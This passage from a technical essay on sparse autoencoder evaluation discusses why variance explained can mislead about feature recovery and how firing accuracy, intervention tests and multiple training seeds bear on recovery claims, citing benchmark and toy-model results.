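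Subtracting the mean matters because feature strengths are usually non-negative, so the mean activation is usually not zero. If five perpendicular features each fire on 40% of inputs with strength 1, the average squared length of an activation is 2, and the squared length of the mean activation is 5 × 0.4² = 0.8. An SAE that always outputs the mean therefore has a mean squared error of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Its variance explained is correctly 0, but code that divides by the average squared length instead would report 1 − 1.2/2 = 40%.

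The formula also divides one average by another, which can give a different result from averaging a ratio over inputs. Suppose two inputs have squared distances of 1 and 9 from the mean, and the SAE's squared errors on them are 0.5 and 0.9. Variance explained is 1 − 1.4/10 = 0.86, but calculating it for each input and then averaging gives 0.70.

### Why good reconstruction looked like recovery

One argument for trusting reconstruction is that if an SAE can use only a few latents per input, any misaligned latent should make reconstruction noticeably worse. This holds when each input contains one feature and only one latent may fire. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the feature then explains 0.8² = 64% of the input's squared length, and a latent at 0.95 explains 90%.

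The argument fails when an SAE can choose many latents from a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, with 20 allowed per input. If 3,200 directions are random, the one closest to any given input has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Subtracting that part and picking the direction closest to what remains removes about 12% of the remainder. After 20 picks, about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, is left. This estimate is rough because it treats each pick as if it came from a new set of random directions. Still, it means that random directions could explain around 90% of any input, even pure noise, if the encoder chose them well. An ordinary SAE chooses all its latents in one step and does worse.

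Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a uniqueness theorem by Donoho and Elad, but it doesn't cover data this dense. It guarantees that a sparse description is unique if it uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features. With 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, μ is about 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only inputs with a single active feature, while these data have 20 on average. Most inputs might still have only one good description, because the theorem describes the worst case, but we can't assume so.

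### A false dictionary with no error

Even with only two features, a wrong dictionary can explain more variance than the correct one. In one example, feature f₁ is present in every input and f₀ is present in half of them. Both have strength 1, and they are perpendicular. The SAE has two latents and no offset, and it can use only one latent per input.

| Dictionary | Error on f₁ | Error on f₁ + f₀ | Mean squared error | Best cosine with f₀ |
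|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₀ (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| f₁ and (f₀ + f₁)/√2 (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The true dictionary has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. The false dictionary has a latent for the pair, which outputs 1.41 and reproduces the input exactly. But the false dictionary never represents f₀ alone, so f₀ fails every commonly used recovery threshold.

Only f₀ varies in these data, and its variance is 0.25. Variance explained is therefore 1 for the false dictionary and 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1 for the true one. The second value is negative because the reconstruction has no offset. With an offset of f₁, a latent along f₀ would reconstruct both kinds of input, and variance explained would also be 1 for the true dictionary.

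Even with an offset, the true dictionary can still have a higher error than the false one. In the example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof, f₁ fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on 40%, and neither fires on the remaining 20%. The false dictionary again has no error. The true one has an error of 0.4 without an offset and 0.13 with the best possible offset, which is two thirds of f₁. The total variance is 0.4, so the true dictionary explains only 67% of it even with that offset.

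Even a small change to a latent's direction can reduce the error. In the earlier, simpler example, rotating the latent for f₁ by a small angle θ towards f₀ raises the error on inputs with f₁ alone by about θ², but lowers the error on inputs with both features by about 2θ. A rotation of 6° lowers the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.40 and leaves the latent's cosine with f₁ at 0.995. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

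The proof assumes an SAE without biases. In their trained SAEs, which do have an offset, features mixed only if their firing was correlated. In the five-feature experiment, at an SAE L0 of 1.8, they varied the correlation between feature 0 and the others from −0.5 to 0.5. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and vanished at zero. This is probably because the offset can supply the average of an omitted feature, and if features fire independently, knowing which latent fired doesn't give a better estimate than that average. The mixing also grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

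### Fifty features and the sparsity-reconstruction plot

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the same effect in a larger model, with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, randomly generated correlations and a true L0 of 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for frequent features were affected most. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct.

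They then built a ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder directions are the true features and whose biases are zero, and limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 fresh samples, its mean squared error was 4.88. The trained SAE's error was 2.73, or 44% lower, although its latents were wrong. The data were the same for both, so the trained SAE would also have the higher variance explained.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ground-truth SAE, which leaves out more than half of the active features and, unlike the trained SAE, has no offset to make up for their average contribution. But the missing offset can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE in the five-feature experiment started from the true features with its biases free to adapt, and training still moved its decoder directions away from those features.

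This result undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers train each architecture at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the architecture with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew such a plot for the 50-feature model and added the ground-truth SAE, changing only its L0. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error, so a reader of the plot would have rejected the correct SAE in favour of one with mixed latents. This happens only at low L0, because at 11 and above the ground-truth SAE has enough active latents to reproduce these data almost exactly.

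The experimenter knows where that boundary lies on synthetic data, but nobody knows where it lies on a language model, so a lower curve there could mean better features or more mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, because mixed latents share components and so overlap. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11, over five seeds. In Gemma 2, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 under 100. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are far too low. Even then it can miss mixing, because mixed latents can be perpendicular to one another, as the example from *Broken Latents* showed.

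### 67% of the variance and three features

In the 50-feature model, the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but learned the wrong features because its L0 was too low. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the target L0 to the true L0 of 20, and their SAEs had one latent per feature. The features fired independently, with magnitudes mostly within about 30% of 1.

In one of the two training regimes, every feature fired on one input in 160. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance in this regime but recovered almost no features (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK, at a threshold of 0.8), while TopK recovered 99.9%.

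In the other regime, with its long tail of rare features, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency and missed some of the most common ones.

Reconstruction can reveal little about rare features because they account for so little of the variance. Feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%, and the rarest half for 0.7%. The features have similar magnitudes, so their shares of the variance are about the same as their shares of the firings. An SAE could miss the rarest 1,600 features completely and still explain 99% of the variance without mixing any features together.

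The same figures suggest that variance explained can hide good feature recovery as well as poor recovery. If the TopK SAE found the most frequent 43% of features, it had directions for nearly all the firings in the data, while the other SAEs had directions for roughly half. Yet all four explained 71% of the variance. If so, most of the TopK SAE's remaining error must come from its encoder, which picked the wrong latents or gave them the wrong strengths. The other three reconstructed the inputs just as well with partly false dictionaries.

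### Does the TopK exception point to the objective or to training?

An SAE can miss the true features because a false dictionary has a lower loss, or because training doesn't find the true dictionary even though it has a lower loss than the one learned. A better optimiser or more data can help only in the second case.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's average limit. But the number of active features in these data varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can follow that variation, unlike TopK, so the true dictionary should suit BatchTopK at least as well.

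The experiment also rules out the known reasons for a loss to favour mixing, which are correlated features, too few latents and too low an L0. Training is therefore the more likely cause, at least for BatchTopK. This isn't conclusive, because the features overlap so much that a one-step encoder makes errors even with the true dictionary, and a false dictionary might work better with that encoder. The Matryoshka SAE also has extra terms in its loss, so it may have failed for a different reason.

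A direct test would be to copy the weights of the successful TopK SAE into a BatchTopK SAE, adjust the encoder, and compare its error with that of the BatchTopK SAE trained from scratch. This would take little compute. If the copied weights have the lower error, training from scratch missed a better solution. If they have the higher error, the false dictionary scores better on the objective than the true one. Training further from the copied weights would then show whether the true features are stable.

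In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma 2, TopK SAEs with partly random weights did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual proxies. But their main argument is that these proxies can't detect recovery, so the proxies can't show that TopK lost its advantage. TopK also kept its lead on the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has correlated and hierarchical features.

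### Random decoders on a real model

The partly random SAEs also show how much reconstruction is possible without learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on one layer of Gemma 2. The fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions, so that only the encoder and the offset were trained, explained 43%. This rose to 57% when they drew the random directions to match the covariance of the activations. An SAE with a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, explained 79%.

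The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has 36% of its squared length outside that starting direction, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with some feature, so those latents could have learned a good deal. Variance explained also separated trained from frozen SAEs better than the other measures. The trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons across two models, compared with 21 of 30 on finding concepts with a single latent and 20 of 30 on targeted edits.

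After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE in the same experiments already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training it explained 86%. Most of the improvement in reconstruction came before the directions had moved far, so little error remained to move them further, which fits a failure of training.

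### SynthSAEBench: the best reconstruction and the best features

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests whether the disagreement persists in larger and more realistic data. Its standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 1 in 2,000, with average magnitudes between 4 and 5. Two thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees, where each parent has four children. At most one of a parent's children can fire at a time, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. The features also have weak random correlations.

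They trained five architectures with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. Four were L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, has no separate encoder and chooses its latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the remainder.
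3. Add that dot product to the latent's activation, and subtract the matching multiple of the direction from the remainder.
4. Repeat until k steps are done.

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had a poor MCC (the average cosine over optimally matched pairs). The Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC but reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between, close to each other. Choosing by reconstruction would therefore have favored an architecture with poor features over the one with the best features.

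This pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. When they made magnitudes vary widely, one part of the pattern changed, and the plain L1 SAEs had the highest MCC. The Matryoshka SAEs also did worse at low L0, which the researchers attribute to latents that had almost stopped firing.

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap grew, variance explained fell for every other architecture but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap to reconstruct better without learning the features.

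The earlier estimate for random directions predicts the same trend. Twenty-five successive picks from 4,096 random directions would explain about 19% of an input's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 34% in 768 and 71% in 256. Matching Pursuit picks directions this way, so it gains most from a crowded space. Testing on held-out data wouldn't expose the problem, because the false combinations work equally well on new inputs.

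Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark and got a different ranking:

| Architecture | Variance explained, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

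They cite these results as more evidence that an SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering features poorly, and one BatchTopK SAE does explain 80% of the variance with an MMCS of only 0.32. But variance explained and MMCS rank the architectures in the same order at k = 20, and at k = 100 they disagree only about JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied. The architecture with the best reconstruction in this table also has the best features.

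The Matryoshka SAE comes last here on both measures but had the highest MCC in the original benchmark results. The two studies used different recovery scores and different values of L0 and, judging by the high MMCS values, may also have used different widths. Until someone tests all the architectures at one width using both recovery scores, the safest reading is that reconstruction sometimes ranks SAEs correctly and sometimes reverses the order.

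### What a low value shows

High variance explained is weak evidence of recovery. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed their data almost perfectly, although most latents aligned with no single feature. A low value can be informative if the SAE has at least one latent per feature and its L0 matches the data. Under those conditions, the true dictionary with a perfect encoder explains all the variance in noise-free data, so any shortfall means a direction is missing or the encoder makes mistakes.

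By that standard, the 67% in the experiment with equal frequencies was already a warning. Korznikov and colleagues write that researchers would usually consider such a value reasonably strong, but that habit comes from work on language models, where nobody knows the highest attainable value. In this experiment, a perfect SAE would have explained 100% of the variance, or a little less with TopK. Because k is fixed at 20 while the number of active features varies, a TopK SAE has to drop an average of about 1.8 of every 20 firings. It drops the weakest ones, so it should lose less than 9% of the variance.

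Low variance explained means much less when the SAE is narrow or its L0 is too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model. The 25 most frequent features have an L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for all 50, so about 31% of firings come from features without a latent. Even an SAE that recovered its 25 features perfectly would leave much of the variance from those firings unexplained. The latents were cleanest when the SAE's L0 was near 7.6, so the right L0 for a narrow SAE is lower than the true L0 of the data.

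A reference SAE makes variance explained easier to interpret in all these cases, because it shows how much variance an SAE with correct directions can explain under the same limits. Its decoder is fixed at the true features, or at the most frequent ones if the SAE is narrow, and only its encoder and offset are trained, at the same L0. Training the encoder matters when features overlap, because an encoder that copied the decoder directions would fire on the wrong inputs and lower the reference's variance explained.

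If the trained SAE scores well below the reference, training has missed a better solution. If it scores higher than the reference, as it did at an L0 of 5 in the 50-feature model, false directions are probably improving its reconstruction, and pushing variance explained higher may make the features worse. If the two scores are equal, the SAE may have found the true features or a false dictionary that reconstructs equally well, and only the cosines can distinguish the two cases.

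## Checking whether a matched latent fires with its feature

Cosine scores and the matchings based on them use only the decoder, but the encoder and its selection rule determine when a latent fires. Reversing every encoder direction in a perfect SAE would leave the decoder heatmap, MMCS and MCC unchanged, but the latents would no longer fire when their features were present. In a TopK SAE, firing also depends on the other latents, because a latent that responds strongly to its feature still outputs zero if k others respond more strongly.

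Variance explained tests the encoder, but it gives one number for the whole SAE and doesn't show which latents fire on the wrong inputs. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows which features each sample contains, so they can check each latent separately.

### Precision, recall and F1

1. Match latents to features by signed cosine, and fix the pairs before looking at any firings.
2. Draw new samples from the generator and record which features are present in each.
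3. Run the trained encoder, including its selection rule, and record which latents output more than zero.
4. For each pair, count the hits (the feature is present and the latent fires), the misses (the feature is present and the latent is silent) and the false alarms (the latent fires without the feature).
5. Compute three scores:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

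F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is low if either is low. Accuracy is misleading for rare features, because if a feature appears in 1 of 2,000 inputs, a latent that never fires is right 99.95% of the time.

Measuring recall for rare features requires many samples. If a feature appears about 50 times in 100,000 samples, its measured recall has a standard error of up to 0.07. A million samples reduce this to about 0.02. The generator in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark produces about 300,000 samples per second, so a million take only a few seconds.

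In the invented example below, a parent feature f₀ appears in 2,000 of 10,000 samples. It appears alone in 600, with child feature f₁ in 700 and with child feature f₂ in the other 700. Latents A, B and C come from three different SAEs. They have the same decoder direction, with a cosine of 0.99 to f₀, but different encoders.

| Latent | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
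| A: accurate encoder | 1,940 | 60 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B: silent when a child is present | 580 | 1,420 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| C: cutoff too low | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

All three latents would count as recovered at any threshold up to 0.99. Latent B shows absorption. Its encoder direction is close to f₀ − f₁ − f₂, so it responds when the parent feature f₀ appears alone, but a child of equal strength cancels the response. *Broken Latents* describes such a latent as tracking its parent feature "with exceptions", which in this example make up 70% of the parent's appearances.

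If the same few latents fire on most of the misses, and their decoder directions contain part of f₀, absorption is the likely cause. For a latent like C, the experimenter can raise the cutoff above zero and recompute the scores. If most of the false alarms are weak activations, precision will improve with little loss of recall.

### Firing accuracy on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its nearest feature, count any activation above zero as a firing, and average the scores over latents. Even their best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, made some firing errors, with an F1 of about 0.88.

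Logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true labels, had a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. A linear readout of the activations can therefore detect most of these features accurately, so the SAE's lower score isn't due to information missing from the activations.

However, the comparison favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 cutoffs for each probe and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data, but they used a cutoff of zero for every SAE latent. Tuning a cutoff for each latent would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

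The two averages also cover different features. Like purity, an average over latents leaves out missed features, and duplicates don't lower it, so F1 needs to be reported with uniqueness or the number of distinct features matched.

As the L0 of the SAEs rose, recall rose and precision fell, because L0 limits both. Suppose every feature has a latent and an average input contains 34 features. An SAE with an L0 of 15 must miss at least 19 of them, so its recall, pooled over all firings, is at most 44%. With an L0 of 45, at least 11 firings are false, so pooled precision is at most 76%. An SAE can gain recall just by firing more latents, so comparing recall between architectures is fair only at the same L0.

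### Accurate firing with inaccurate directions

Latents can also fire almost exactly when they should while their decoder directions are clearly wrong. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin reports that the loop of experiments raised F1 on the benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes, while MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. When a reader asked whether this was odd, Chanin said he was surprised too, because he had assumed that hedging in such a narrow SAE would prevent the encoder from being this accurate.

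Part of the explanation is that MCC has a ceiling for a narrow SAE. Even the decoder that Chanin trained on the true firings reached only about 0.87.

Some of the improvement in F1 came from a different encoder. Claude adapted LISTA, a 2010 method that trains a network to approximate a slower sparse coding algorithm. The SAE encodes the input as usual, computes the difference between the input and its reconstruction, and uses that difference to adjust the activations. A single adjustment with a weight of 0.3 worked best. With more than three adjustments, the SAEs tended to explain more of the variance, but their latents tracked the true features less well.

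A commenter reported an even higher F1, 0.989, with a rule that runs after training. For each active latent, it computes

score = (x − x̂) · dⱼ + zⱼ

where dⱼ has length 1. This is how much of the direction dⱼ remains in the input after subtracting the contributions of the offset and all the other latents. If the score is below a cutoff, the rule sets the latent to zero.

In the four-feature example, suppose only f₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is present, with strength 1. Latent 4 correctly outputs 1, but latent 1, which points along (1, 0, 0), falsely outputs 0.2. The reconstruction is then (0.8, 0, 0.8), and the error x − x̂ is (−0.2, 0, 0). Latent 1's score is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and latent 4's is −0.12 + 1 = 0.88. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore removes only the false firing.

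The rule doesn't change the decoder, so it affects F1 but not the cosine similarities. It can score higher than the linear probes because each probe detects its feature separately, while the rule accounts for what the other latents have already explained. However, both high scores come from searches on one synthetic model. Chanin's early tests on language models were inconclusive, and the commenter had not tested the rule on them.

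### Why neither result guarantees the other

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 theoretical paper at the machine learning conference ICML, states that recovering a feature's direction doesn't in general imply recovering its firing pattern, or the reverse. The two coincide only under special conditions, for example when a single feature dominates the relevant inputs. The paper also states that a latent in the usual encoder, which has one ReLU, can fire correctly only if a single linear cutoff can approximate the correct firing rule.

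The four-feature example shows this limit if we change it so that every feature that fires has a strength of exactly 1 or 2. When f₁ and f₃ are both present, the first and third coordinates of x are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 2). When f₄ is present alone with strength 2, they are (1.2, 1.6), which lies inside the square formed by those four points. The latent's response before the ReLU is a linear function plus a constant, so if it is positive at all four corners, it is also positive inside the square. A latent that always fires when f₁ is present therefore also fires when f₄ is present alone with strength 2, however well the SAE is trained. A more powerful encoder could tell these cases apart, because no other combination of features with these strengths gives (1.2, 0, 1.6).

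*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026), a workshop paper, argues that even a correct dictionary and an exact reconstruction don't guarantee correct activations. The first worked sample in the four-feature example has two exact decompositions, so an SAE with all four true directions can reconstruct it exactly while firing latents 1 and 3 by mistake. The paper derives an upper bound on the activation error that depends on sparsity and on the overlap between dictionary directions, and a lower bound that it attributes to instability between the encoder and the decoder. Adding a self-consistency term to the training loss reportedly improved the activations on synthetic and real data.

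*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that learning to infer the activations in one pass is difficult, even when the dictionary is known and fixed. The original LISTA work needed a specialised recurrent network to do it well, which the paper cites as a sign that an SAE's near-linear encoder may not be expressive enough.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the encoder loses. Their synthetic data had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with about 60 active at once. After training, they kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder's output with activations optimised separately for each sample. They then compared both sets of activations with the true ones. The table shows their results for equally frequent features.

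| SAE | Features | Decoder cosine | Correlation with true activations, encoder | Correlation with true activations, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

In the top two rows, the directions are nearly perfect and most of the error in the activations comes from the encoder. Optimising the activations of the smaller ReLU SAE raised its variance explained from 0.66 to 0.89 without changing any direction. In the bottom row, the directions are wrong, so optimising the activations does not help. Therefore, if optimised activations match the true features much better than the encoder's output does, the problem is in the encoder.

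Choi and colleagues call their correlation MCC, but it compares activations, whereas the benchmark's MCC compares directions. Their correlation also differs from F1 because firing on the right inputs with the wrong strengths lowers a latent's correlation but not its F1.

Choi and colleagues also trained dictionaries without an encoder, optimising each sample's activations throughout training, and recovered both directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where Matching Pursuit's more flexible encoding gave better reconstruction but worse features. The difference may arise because features in their study fire independently, while the benchmark has correlations, hierarchy and SAEs with too few latents, all of which reward false combinations.

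### Testing latents by intervention

Bal changed the activations of matched latents and measured the effect. The small network that supplied the true features also reconstructs its inputs, so Bal could trace every change to the output for a specific feature.

- **Ablation.** Present inputs in which only feature i is active, set the matched latent to zero, and measure how far the output for feature i falls. Divide this by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio of 100 means that the latent affects its own feature 100 times as much as the others.
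- **Steering.** Present inputs without feature i, force the latent to a fixed value, and measure how far the output for feature i rises compared with the others.

Bal also recorded how often the latent fired on inputs with the feature present. If it never fired on them, ablating it there cannot have any effect, because it is already at zero. Bal calls such latents causally inert.

The fired fraction is recall, but Bal measured it on inputs containing a single feature, so it cannot detect absorption. Latent B in the earlier table fires when its parent feature is alone, so its fired fraction would be close to 1, although its recall on ordinary samples is 0.29. The fraction also ignores false positives, so a latent that fires on every input would score 1. Comparing it with ordinary recall still helps explain why a latent fails to fire. If the latent doesn't fire even when its feature is alone,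 it has a faulty encoder or the wrong sign. If it fails only when other features are present, probably other latents fire instead.

Bal compared a good SAE (TopK with k = 4) with a degraded one (k = 13). In the good SAE, the median ablation ratio was 169. In the degraded SAE it was exactly zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their features.

### The 77% figure

Bal's abstract claims that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 cosine threshold in a degraded SAE were inert, but the body of the paper doesn't support this. The 77% comes from dividing those 17 silent latents by 22, which is the number of features that the network represents. Each of these was paired with its nearest latent, however far away it was. Only one of the 17 silent latents had passed the threshold, with a cosine of 0.92.

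SAEs with this setting had recovered no more features than random latents would, so most of the 17 pairs were close only by chance, and there was little reason to expect those latents to fire. The 9% figure for the good SAE is sound because all 22 of its features passed the threshold and two of the matched latents were inert.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a pipeline designed to give the same results on every run, and counted inert latents only among the features that had passed.

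| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Inert among those | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation ratio | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering ratio | 38 | 17 |

The inert share in the degraded SAE is now 17%, which is not clearly different from 9% with counts this small. The degraded SAE recovered 82% of the features, compared with 11% before. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new pipeline, which caused training to produce different weights. But recovery in the earlier SAEs varied by only about 6 percentage points between seeds, so a 71-point increase suggests that something else in the setup changed too.

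The rerun does support the weaker claim that, among latents that fired, those with higher cosine similarity tended to have higher ablation ratios. The correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the ablation ratio was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. If this holds more widely, cosine similarity is a poorer guide to a latent's effect in a bad SAE, which is where experimenters most need a guide.

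### Opposite features that share a latent

The two inert latents in the good SAE had almost perfect cosines, 0.9997 and 0.9998 in absolute value. Both cases came from pairs of features that point in almost opposite directions. The cosine between features 1 and 8 is −0.9998, and latent 78 was the nearest match for both. It points along feature 1 and fired on every input that contained feature 1. Its response to feature 8 is negative, and the encoder sets negative responses to zero. Features 0 and 5 shared latent 22 in the same way.

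As in the earlier example with directions +1 and −1, unsigned matching counted all four features as recovered.

All the inert latents in the rerun's table come from such pairs. Bal counts five pairs, two in the good SAE and three in the degraded one, but 0/5 and 1/8 appear in both, so only three are distinct. When Bal ran the same code on Windows instead of Linux, one more inert latent appeared in the degraded SAE, with a cosine of 0.924. It had no opposite partner and narrowly missed being among the k largest.

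Steering worked on these latents even though ablation had no effect. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value raised the output for feature 8, with a ratio of 310. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for controlling it. This holds for the decoder direction, but the SAE never produces a negative activation, so the result does not show how the SAE represents feature 8.

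The results don't establish Bal's claims that the SAE learned one latent for each opposite pair and that better training cannot remove the problem. The degraded SAE also had one latent for features 2 and 4, but in the good SAE both features had matched latents that fired, so the good SAE probably had a separate latent for each. It may also have had a separate latent for feature 8. Its 128 latents left plenty of room, and even if one had a cosine of +0.998 with feature 8, an unsigned search would still have chosen latent 78, whose cosine of −0.9997 is larger in absolute value.

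Repeating the match with signed cosines would show whether the SAE recovered feature 8. The feature would count as recovered if the match found a latent along it that fires, and as missed otherwise. Latent 78 would not count as a recovery in either case, which is why the procedure above starts with signed matching.

The rerun covers one training run per SAE on one 8-dimensional toy network, so the inert rates don't generalize to other SAEs.

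Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. GPT-2's true feature directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the average activations on its positive and negative prompts, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the matched latent was inert for one of them. This result is compatible with a true rate of inert matches anywhere from below 1% to about 58%.

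## How many seeds a recovery claim needs

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries because training starts from random weights. A single run therefore tests only one SAE, but a claim about a method, such as "TopK SAEs recover these features", is also a prediction about future runs. How well a study supports such a claim depends on the number of runs and on what the experimenter changed between them.

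### What varies between runs

| Source of variation | How it can affect recovery |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | They influence which of several solutions training reaches |
| Training samples and their order | They change every update and, for a rare feature, the number of examples |
| Directions of the true features | They determine which features overlap, and how much |
| Correlations, hierarchy and firing frequencies | They determine which features the SAE gains by mixing |
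| Software and hardware | Small rounding differences can grow into different weights |

A seed may control all of these or only one, and many studies vary only the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Plascencia used one set of 256 feature directions for every run, and the 20 SAEs in each setting also shared their training samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds per setting on one released benchmark, whose feature directions and hierarchy are fixed.

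Redrawing the feature directions matters less in a large test than in a small one. With 256 random features in 64 dimensions, the closest pair has an absolute cosine between about 0.47 and 0.56 in nine draws out of ten, so another draw would probably have been about as crowded as Plascencia's. With four random features in three dimensions, nearly half of all draws contain a pair with an absolute cosine above 0.9, so a toy result from one draw may depend heavily on luck.

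Redrawing the correlations between features can change which features the SAE mixes. In the earlier five-feature experiment, reversing the correlations reversed the sign of the mixing. A study that uses one random correlation matrix therefore shows only one of many possible error patterns.

Suppose the choice of features and the initial weights each add a standard deviation of 0.05 to the recovery score. An experimenter can afford 20 runs:

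| Design | Standard error of the mean, for new draws of features |
|---|---|
| 1 set of features, 20 initialisations | 0.051 |
| 5 sets of features, 4 initialisations each | 0.025 |
| 20 sets of features, 1 initialisation each | 0.016 |

The first design also looks the most precise if the experimenter ignores the variation between draws of features, because the standard error calculated from the 20 scores alone is 0.011. Drawing new features and correlations for every run is better unless the claim concerns one particular dataset.

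### Why the run is the unit of replication

Suppose an SAE recovers 600 of 1,000 features. Treating the features as 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% interval of 57% to 63%. This interval estimates how the same SAE would score on other features of the same kind. It can't predict the next run's score, because all 1,000 results come from the same initial weights and training. The results also depend on one another. For example, if one latent mixes two features, both may fall below the threshold.

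Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, and a standard formula shows how large it can be. If the results for any two features in a run have a correlation of ρ, then N features are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones for predicting the next run. With 4,096 features and a correlation of just 0.01, that is about 98. Adding more features can never raise it above 1/ρ, or 100.

Bootstrapping within one SAE also doesn't measure variation between seeds, as Bal acknowledges. Bal drew features at random, with replacement, from one trained SAE and recomputed the median 10,000 times. For the good SAE in the rerun, the median steering ratio was 37.7, with a 95% interval of 33.1 to 41.8. In the original experiment, the good SAE with the same k had a median of 149.9, more than three times the upper limit of that interval. The two medians cover slightly different sets of features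 and other parts of the setup may have changed, but a reader couldn't have predicted from the narrow interval that another run could differ this much.

### Intervals and zero-success bounds

With n independent runs whose scores have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the mean is

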